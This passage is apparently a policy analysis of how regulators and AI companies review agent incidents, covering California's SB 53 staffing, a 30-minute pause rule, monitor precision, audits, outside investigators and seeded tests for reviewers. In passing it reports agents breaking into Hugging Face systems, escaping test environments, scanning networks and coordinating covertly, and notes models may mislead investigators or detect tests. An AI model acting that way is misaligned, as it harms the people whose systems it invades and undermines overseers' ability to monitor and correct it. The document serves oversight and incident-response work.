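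The same budget papers describe the office's project to replace California's emergency call system with a digital one. The state began paying for it in 2018–19 and expected to finish by 2022, at a five-year cost of $132 million. It has spent $456.6 million since 2019, and the office now expects to finish in 2030. The office paused the project in late 2024 after dispatch centres reported outages and lost or misrouted calls. According to the committee's staff, the office's earlier updates to the legislature "did not mention or understated significant challenges".

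A telephone network has little in common with an AI agent, and different people will presumably work on each, so the case is more interesting for how the legislature's reviewers handled it. The Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises legislators on the budget, had not built any part of the system. It asked whether the failures were technical or came from poor coordination between suppliers, what evidence showed that the new plan would fix them, and which other plans the office running the project had considered. These were good questions that did not take an engineer to ask, but the analysts could not answer them. They recommended a pause until the office running the project did, or possibly an independent assessment.

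According to CalMatters, Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher and a lead author of the state report that shaped SB 53, thinks the law's effect depends heavily on the agencies that enforce it and their resources. The office's first annual report on the incidents it has reviewed should provide some evidence on this, and is due on 1 January 2027 under the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The report will not name the AI models involved, and the public can't obtain the underlying incident reports through records requests. Outsiders may learn how many incidents the office reviewed without being able to tell whether it reviewed them well.

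### What an authority needs besides staff

Suppose a developer tells California that it has fixed the cause of a serious incident. To check this, officials would need specialists to interpret the transcripts and logs. They would also need a legal right to get those records, somewhere secure to keep them, and computers to search them, none of which a salary budget covers.

The legal powers are weaker than SB 53's supporters first proposed. Amendments in September 2025 removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. According to the legislature's summary of the bill, the emergency office receives reports and the attorney general handles enforcement. The summary lists no power for the office to demand a transcript. If the two officials doubt a company's account, they can ask for more information, but they may have to persuade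 the Department of Justice to make the company answer.

Access can also create security risks. Three industry groups that opposed parts of the bill warned that the office would have to take serious steps to protect developers' risk summaries from criminals and foreign governments. The groups had an interest in disclosing less, but their concern is reasonable, because a transcript that shows exactly how an agent broke into a server could help somebody repeat the attack. An office that can't store such a transcript safely has a good reason not to ask for it.

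Computing is an easily overlooked cost of reviewing incidents, because most of the work appears to be reading. Wijk and colleagues used $400,000 of computing credits on the Hugging Face intrusion, nearly two-thirds of what the governor proposed for a year of the emergency office's SB 53 work. Cheaper models might reduce the cost, and most incidents will be smaller. But if OpenAI had sent California all 1,196 transcripts, two officials could not have read them unaided, and paying for AI help would have used up much of their budget.

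Pay also limits whom an authority can hire. The $618,000 comes to $309,000 for each of the two posts, but salaries would be lower, since the money presumably also has to cover benefits, equipment and other costs. Someone who can read both server logs and model reasoning could probably earn far more at an AI company. Resignations hurt small teams most, and a team of two would lose half of its staff and perhaps all of its knowledge of one subject if one person left.

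An authority can make up for some of this by keeping outside experts on call. Faigman tried something similar for courts by helping to found JuriLytics, a company that hired academics to review expert reports. For a trial court in Mississippi, it supplied two independent reviews of each side's reports on auditing standards and two more on causation and damages. The company closed in 2020. Faigman recalls that many lawyers preferred feedback that supported their case, while several judges disliked hiring a profit-making company and said they would probably welcome the same service from a nonprofit. This is one founder's account, but it suggests that a panel of experts needs funding between cases and a host organization that officials are willing to use.

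CNAS (2025), a research group in Washington, recommends building connections in advance between the agencies and other organisations that would have to respond to an AI incident. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange the confidential reports they receive through a platform that financial regulators already use. New York and Illinois are about to start receiving reports, and sharing them could spare three small teams from each having to work out the same incident alone. Sharing would help less if all three teams had only the same paragraph from the company.

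### Whether a small technical team is enough

The best argument for a small team is that the company can do most of the work, because it already has the logs, computers and engineers. Two capable officials could ask it to show that the monitor was connected, supply a sample of activity from just below the alert threshold, and rerun the agent after the repair. Those requests might take an afternoon to write and the company's staff a week to answer. Two people who insist on such evidence could easily learn more than a team of 50 that only reads summaries. A small team may also have very few reports to review, because SB 53's definition is narrow.

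This works only if the team can require companies to hand over records. Misra's expert asked for Horizon's error logs and failed to get them. The EU's AI Office can send companies formal requests for information, but California's emergency office apparently has no equivalent power. Officials who have that power also need to know which records exist. An official who has never heard of below-threshold sampling won't ask for it.

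Someone also has to judge the answers. The FAA had its own engineers and still relied on Boeing's account of MCAS. Even Wijk and colleagues had to trust an AI's analysis of much of the material from the Hugging Face intrusion. Two officials would do worse if a second serious incident occurred in the same week. They also could not respond immediately at all hours, because covering a single desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time people before allowing for holidays. The emergency office's ordinary duty staff could take the first call, but they would need simple instructions about when to wake a specialist.

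A small team seems able to notice gaps in a report and decide what to ask for next. It is much less likely to be able to tell whether a repair has removed the cause of an incident, unless it can bring in outside specialists and give them the company's records. The eight posts proposed for California's Department of Justice could help with legal demands, but the budget request doesn't say how many of the people hired would have technical training.

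## Review arrangements for AI incidents, compared with the evidence

Reviewers may lack time, access to records, independence from the company under review, or knowledge of how evidence can be flawed. Companies and lawmakers can make up for these gaps through hiring, or by changing when reviewers have to decide, who else takes part and which records they get. Each of the main arrangements helps with only some of the gaps.

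| Arrangement | Status, early December 2026 | Who decides | What it mainly supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-minute pause rule | In use at OpenAI | Paged staff | Time |
| Mixed teams with named decision rights | In development at OpenAI | A named person for each decision | Knowledge |
| Internal audit | Proposed for AI companies | The board, on the auditors' advice | Access, some independence |
| Outside investigators | Voluntary | The company; investigators only report | Access, knowledge, some independence |
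| Illinois audits | Start in January 2028 | Auditors judge compliance, not incidents | Independence |
| Preservation and near-miss rules | Mostly proposed | Lawmakers set what companies keep and report | Access |

No published experiment appears to have compared AI incident reviewers who had one of these arrangements with reviewers who did not. The evidence comes from related experiments and from incidents that went badly without these arrangements.

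### The 30-minute pause rule

Since the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI has expected paged staff to pause an agent's activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also building a system to stop an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page.

The rule lets people act before they understand what they are looking at. This is useful because people often notice the important fact without seeing why it matters, as most of McAuliff and Kovera's mock jurors did with the biased research assistant. But nobody has published a test of the rule. OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have paged staff a day before the break-in, but that doesn't show what the staff would have done.

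How the rule applies depends on whether a "false" alert means that the agent didn't do what the monitor flagged, or that it did but the act was harmless. In June 2026, OpenAI's responders confirmed that agents were scanning its network and attributed this to a hacking test. The rule would have required a pause under the first meaning, but under the second the responders might have closed the alert well within half an hour. A company could avoid the ambiguity by requiring staff to show that the agent's instructions allowed the activity, not just explain why it happened.

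The price of the rule depends on how often it stops harmless work:

needless pauses a year = paged alerts a year × (1 − precision) × share of false alerts that staff can't rule out in time

The first two rows of the table use the monitors from the earlier example of a company with a million agent sessions a week. The other two rows assume that only ten severe alerts a week page anyone.

| Alerts that page staff | Precision | False alerts a year | Needless pauses if staff rule out 90% in time | Needless pauses if staff rule out 50% in time |
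|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,090 a week (one monitor) | 1.8% | 260,000 | 26,000 | 130,000 |
| 172 a week (two monitors, independent errors) | 42% | 5,200 | 520 | 2,600 |
| 10 a week | 10% | 468 | 47 | 234 |
| 10 a week | 50% | 260 | 26 | 130 |

Paging staff for every alert from one monitor would cause about 71 needless pauses a day, which no company would tolerate. With ten alerts a week and a precision of 10%, there would be about one needless pause a week if staff could rule out most of the false alerts in time. If each pause lasted four hours, the company would lose roughly eight days of work a year, spread over many separate runs. If staff could rule out only half of the false alerts in time, the loss would rise to 39 days with the same monitor. Giving on-call staff quick access to logs and to the people who designed the test may therefore prevent more needless pauses than buying a better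 monitor.

The amount of work lost to pauses also depends on how much each one stops. Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) warns that companies may suspend whole systems unnecessarily if they can't see how far an AI incident extends. OpenAI is developing tools to pause specific workloads, agents or types of evaluation, which should help.

Individual pauses are easy to justify. At ten alerts a week and 10% precision, if staff rule out 90% of the false alerts and never dismiss a real one, slightly more than half of the pauses will be for real incidents. Pausing is then worthwhile if, in a real incident, it prevents about twice as much harm as the delay causes. Even in the table's first row, about 15% of pauses would be for real incidents, so pausing would have to prevent between six and seven times as much harm as the delay causes. A break-in at another company could easily exceed that. The greater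 danger is that people who have paused harmless work 70 times in a day will start to accept weaker proof that an alert is false. The company's count of pauses would then fall, which would look like an improvement.

### Mixed teams and named decision rights

OpenAI's planned protocol will name the specialists and decision-makers for each response. It will also list behaviour that staff must escalate, including attempts to get round a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and evasion of another company's security. Such a list is useful because an on-call engineer who sees agents leaving each other notes can report it without first working out why it matters.

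*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the October guidance from US agencies recommends that executives be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, once they know the risks. This makes sense for restarting. It would be a mistake for pausing, because waiting for an executive to understand the risks could easily take longer than 30 minutes.

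Ghanem offers a better way to divide the decisions. He treats reversibility as the most important consideration in deciding how much an AI system may do without approval, and the same reasoning works for staff. A junior engineer can safely have the power to pause a run because someone else can restart it an hour later. Nobody can undo a break-in that follows a careless restart. Ghanem would also have a named owner accept the remaining risk and sign off incidents, and would keep that person outside the team that builds or runs the models. A company could allocate decisions like this:

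| Decision | Who makes it | What they need first | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause a run | Any one paged responder | The alert | The run stops after 30 minutes |
| Isolate a server | Security lead | Network and access logs | The server stays isolated |
| Classify the event | Security and alignment leads, who write separate opinions first | Transcript and logs | The company treats it as an incident |
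| Notify outsiders | Named lawyer | Known facts and a list of unknowns | A preliminary notice goes out before the legal deadline |
| Restart | Named executive outside the team that owns the test | Evidence summary and the result of a rerun | The run stays paused |

The opinions are kept separate because combining judges' separate answers improved accuracy in Carro's debate experiments, while discussion did not. A mixed team can still fail if its members share a reason to keep quiet, or if an engineer with the right to pause a run expects trouble for doing so. Ghanem suggests holding drills and recording how long staff take to stop an agent. These drills would be more useful if the most junior person on call sometimes had to stop the agent.

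### The federal incident-response practices

The October guidance sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Several of them let companies make decisions before an incident. NIST advises companies to write a policy that matches defined scenarios to intended responses, and to build software that enforces it automatically. Engineers can explain a scenario to lawyers and executives over several weeks, when nobody needs an immediate answer. The guidance also calls for drills that cover detection, response, recovery and reporting.

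Companies are to test their controls before using them, with both people and AI systems as attackers, and to assume that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses. They are also to validate and secure the monitors themselves. A company that did so should have some of the error rates that reviewers need.

The guidance cautions against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that companies rely on them almost entirely, because people can't read so much material. Reading a million sessions a week, at ten minutes each, would take about 4,200 full-time staff. A realistic alternative is to have people read samples and to use fixed controls, such as a short list of permitted websites, which can block an agent without anyone judging its intentions.

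The practices are less than two months old, so there is no evidence yet of whether they work. Companies can ignore them, and a company that follows them still makes every decision they describe. Drills also tend to rehearse events that somebody has already imagined. For example, OpenAI's staff could have practised responding to a stolen password many times and still been unprepared for agents that built a message board out of folder names.

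### Internal audit

Internal auditors work for the company but report directly to its board, so the managers whose work they examine don't control what directors hear. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes an arrangement in which a chief audit executive would propose a plan, the board would approve it, and the auditors would examine the company's models, the systems around them or its governance.

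Audits of models give the most direct evidence of danger, but their findings go out of date fastest and they need scarce specialists. Audits of systems cover logging, access, monitoring and incident response. Gomez and colleagues think ordinary IT and security auditors already have many of the skills for these audits, which is probably right for some of the checks on incident review. An IT auditor could pick 50 closed alerts at random, confirm that the monitor was connected to each run, and check whether each closing note matched the system logs, but might not notice that an engineer had misread a model's chain of thought. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head of audit who can bring in outside specialists, with limits on who sees the most sensitive material.

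By one estimate, major models come out roughly every 110 days, so about three releases would pass between annual audits. A monitor's false-alarm rate can triple when the agents' model changes, so a company would do better to check its monitors at each model change than on a fixed schedule.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* proposes a design but reports no trial of it. Internal audit is already standard in banking, yet U.S. Bank's alert caps lasted for years. An auditor who reported directly to the board could have shown directors the below-threshold test results without the chief compliance officer editing the slides, but only if someone had thought to audit the caps. Gomez and colleagues also repeat Schuett's 2024 warning that auditors may struggle to stay independent in fast-moving companies led by their founders.

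Some AI companies will need an arrangement of this kind anyway. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to make the board, or an equivalent body, responsible for assurance that their risk management is adequate, but it does not require them to use internal auditors.

### Outside investigators with access to raw records

METR, which helped investigate the Hugging Face intrusion, wants companies to log every case of serious agent misbehaviour and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or reviewing it closely. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, an investigation would first establish what the agents did, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning changed, and whether they deceived people or would have gone further in other circumstances.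 It would then look for the cause in the models' training and assess whether the developer's planned fix would remove it.

The investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data with automated classifiers. The search could show how often similar behaviour occurred in training, which would help estimate the base rate that incident reports usually lack. Rerunning the model after the repair is one of the few ways an outsider can check whether the cause is gone. Investigators might also remove part of the training data, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour disappears.

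METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower one first to establish the basic facts. Neither would help an engineer decide whether to pause a run, though the narrower one might help them decide whether to restart it. In the Hugging Face investigation, a larger set of transcripts led even expert investigators to revise their findings, which is the best evidence that access matters.

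Currently, the company decides whether to let investigators in and what they may study. GovAI recommends that lawmakers require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Johnson reports that critics think OpenAI and Anthropic depend too heavily on a few little-known nonprofits, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why they don't use established cybersecurity firms. OpenAI also hired CrowdStrike. A security firm is probably better at finding out whether an intruder still has access, but METR has more experience with why agents misbehave. Its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 documented 44 incidents at several companies, so its staff can compare new incidents with those.

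A stronger objection to METR's role is that it relies on developers to grant access voluntarily. It has run pilot projects with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and an investigator who embarrasses one of them may worry about not being invited back. A regulator could reduce this pressure by choosing the investigator from a panel agreed in advance.

Investigators with good access may still reach wrong conclusions. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding results, gives models an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators, and that there is no reliable scientific method for minimising this problem. An agent that behaves well in an investigator's rerun may have changed since the incident or recognised that it was being tested. Investigators can reduce the risk by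 relying on logs that the agent couldn't alter and by hiding the rerun among ordinary work.

### Annual audits under Illinois law

From 1 January 2028, Illinois law will require large developers of advanced AI to undergo an independent audit every year. California and New York have no such requirement, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The developer hires the auditor, who checks the developer's compliance, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The act also sets rules for access and for keeping, reporting and publishing the results, according to the official summary on LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification.

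The audits are separate from incident reports, which developers send to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Developers usually have 72 hours to report an incident, but only 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). An auditor could help these officials by finding incidents that a developer should have reported but did not. That help may come late, because state officials will start receiving reports in January 2027, a year before the audit requirement begins. Even after that, if an incident happens just after one audit, the next could be nearly a year away.

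Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that large developers' duty to have a safety framework also begins in January 2028. Auditors will largely check each company against a framework it wrote itself. A company whose framework covers only the monitoring of coding agents can pass while its research agents run unmonitored. Compliance can mean little, as when the FAA followed its procedure in certifying the 737 MAX and still didn't understand MCAS. The state would learn more if auditors could choose closed alerts at random and read the transcripts than if they checked the paperwork again. Because the developer pays for the audit, the state should also watch for convenient reviewers like the one U.S. Bank used to validate its monitoring.

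### Preserving data and reporting near misses

All of these reviewers depend on surviving records. According to Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance*, the agencies warn that an incomplete trail of an AI agent's decisions, tool use and data access complicates audits and incident response. GovAI wants the law to specify which records developers must preserve, and to cover incidents in training, testing and internal use. It also recommends more reliable ways to trace an agent to its operator.

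Companies have to keep records before they know anything has gone wrong. A company that deleted transcripts after 30 days would have had nothing left to examine in a case like the false police tip, which Anthropic took about two months to discover. Storage costs and the sensitivity of the data are reasons not to keep everything forever, but a retention period should at least exceed the longest delay companies have seen in detecting an incident.

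GovAI would also require reports of near misses, which can reveal a weakness before it causes harm. This could overwhelm small state offices. According to Johnson, many researchers at AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of agents may have escaped their test environments in the summer of 2026. If a state had received 1,000 reports in three months and spent two hours on each, it would have needed 2,000 hours, about twice what two officials can work in that time. Companies could instead send quarterly counts of near misses by type, with a full report for any in which an agent reached an outside system.

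Each count of near misses should come with the monitor's coverage, because a company that extends its monitoring from half of its agents to all of them may report twice as many without becoming any less safe. Matias and Zhang warn that reporting will be unreliable without common standards for what counts as an AI incident and how to analyse one afterwards. They also think New York's law gives some organisations a reason to avoid reporting, and suggest reducing the burden of filing reports.

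GovAI proposes piloting a safe harbour to make companies less reluctant to report incidents. It would give them some legal protection for early, candid reports. There is no evidence yet of how AI companies would respond, and a generous safe harbour could protect a reckless company that reported promptly. Lawmakers might limit that risk by keeping the report itself out of lawsuits while leaving the underlying logs available as evidence.

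### A one-page evidence summary

Most executives and directors will continue to decide from a page that someone else wrote, so the content of the page matters. For the invented overnight case, a more useful summary than "unauthorised access, contained" would fill in these lines:

| Line | Entry for the overnight case |
|---|---|
| Established facts | Network logs show that the agent reached one outside website with a password from an old file. |
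| Base rate | About 1 session in 10,000 contains a real incident. Of the last 20 confirmed outside connections, 6 were real incidents. |
| Precision | Of the last 200 alerts at this threshold, 4 were real. |
| Coverage | The monitor was connected throughout. It read commands and written reasoning, but not the browser. |
| Not examined | Nobody has read the first three hours of the transcript or rerun the agent. |
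| Strongest innocent explanation | A colleague planted the password as part of the test. The test's designer has not replied. |
| Strongest harmful explanation | The agent knew the rule and looked for a way round it. A new password rule would not stop it. |
| Decision needed | Whether to restart the run, by noon |

The entries use counts because "2%" could come from 50 alerts or 5,000. With four real alerts out of 200, the true precision could plausibly be between 0.5% and 5%. The base rate has two figures because the first is no longer the right comparison once the logs confirm the connection. A director who dismissed the event because only 2% of alerts are real would ignore the stronger evidence on the line above.

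An innocent explanation is most useful if it comes with a way to check it, such as a call to the test's designer. The page also needs a harmful explanation, because a company that wants to resume work can easily think of innocent ones. Each explanation should be written by the person who believes it. In the overnight case, the security engineer would write the innocent explanation and the alignment researcher the harmful one, and both would sign the page.

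Grunde-McLaughlin's small studies of web agents give some support for listing what is uncertain, and Khan's debate experiments give some support for presenting both sides. A neat page could still make a board overconfident. One of Grunde-McLaughlin's displays had that effect on people who missed the agent's errors. Staff may also learn to write "full coverage" every time. Ghanem suggests auditing decision records for missing fields, and an auditor could also check a few completed fields against the logs.

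### Testing reviewers with seeded cases

OpenAI plans to test its technical controls regularly with automated probes. A company can test its reviewers with seeded cases, which have known answers. It could take these cases from old incidents with settled facts or stage them in a sealed environment. For each real incident, it would include a harmless event that looks similar, so that a reviewer could not get a perfect score by stopping everything.

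The test cases should arrive through the normal queue, and someone outside the team should keep a sealed list of them. Reviewers would record one decision before seeing the monitor's score and another afterwards. The company would score both whether reviewers recognised the incident and what they decided to do, then tell them the answer soon enough for them to learn from it. Ghanem also proposes tracking review times and how often reviewers overrule the monitor. A reviewer who never overrules a monitor known to make mistakes is probably not examining the cases.

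A reviewer who catches 24 of 30 seeded incidents has a catch rate of 80%, with a 95% interval of roughly 61% to 92%. Even a reviewer who catches all 30 could still miss about one incident in nine over the long run. A test this small can identify serious weakness, since someone who catches only 12 of 30 almost certainly has a true rate below 60%. It can't rank two competent reviewers or show that a course modestly improved performance.

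A test needs about 200 seeded incidents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between catch rates of 80% and 90%. The company in the earlier example, with its 21 alert reviewers, could reach that number in three months by adding about 15 seeded incidents and 15 harmless lookalikes to the queue each week. At ten minutes each, the extra cases would take the team about five hours a week in total. To measure the effect of a training course, the company would need three months of cases before the course and another three months after it. Each period would need somewhat more than 200 incidents because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other.

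Twelve executives who each judged one seeded incident a month would produce 144 results in a year. That is enough to find a mistake that many of them make, such as never asking about coverage, but too few to compare two kinds of training unless several companies pooled their results.

Seeded cases measure performance only on the kinds of incident that somebody thought to include. They also lose their value if reviewers learn to recognise them, so Ghanem advises companies to keep test sets confidential and change them regularly. The person with the sealed list has to be reachable whenever a seeded case is in the queue. Otherwise, a convincing case could stop real work or lead a lawyer to report a fictitious incident to the state.
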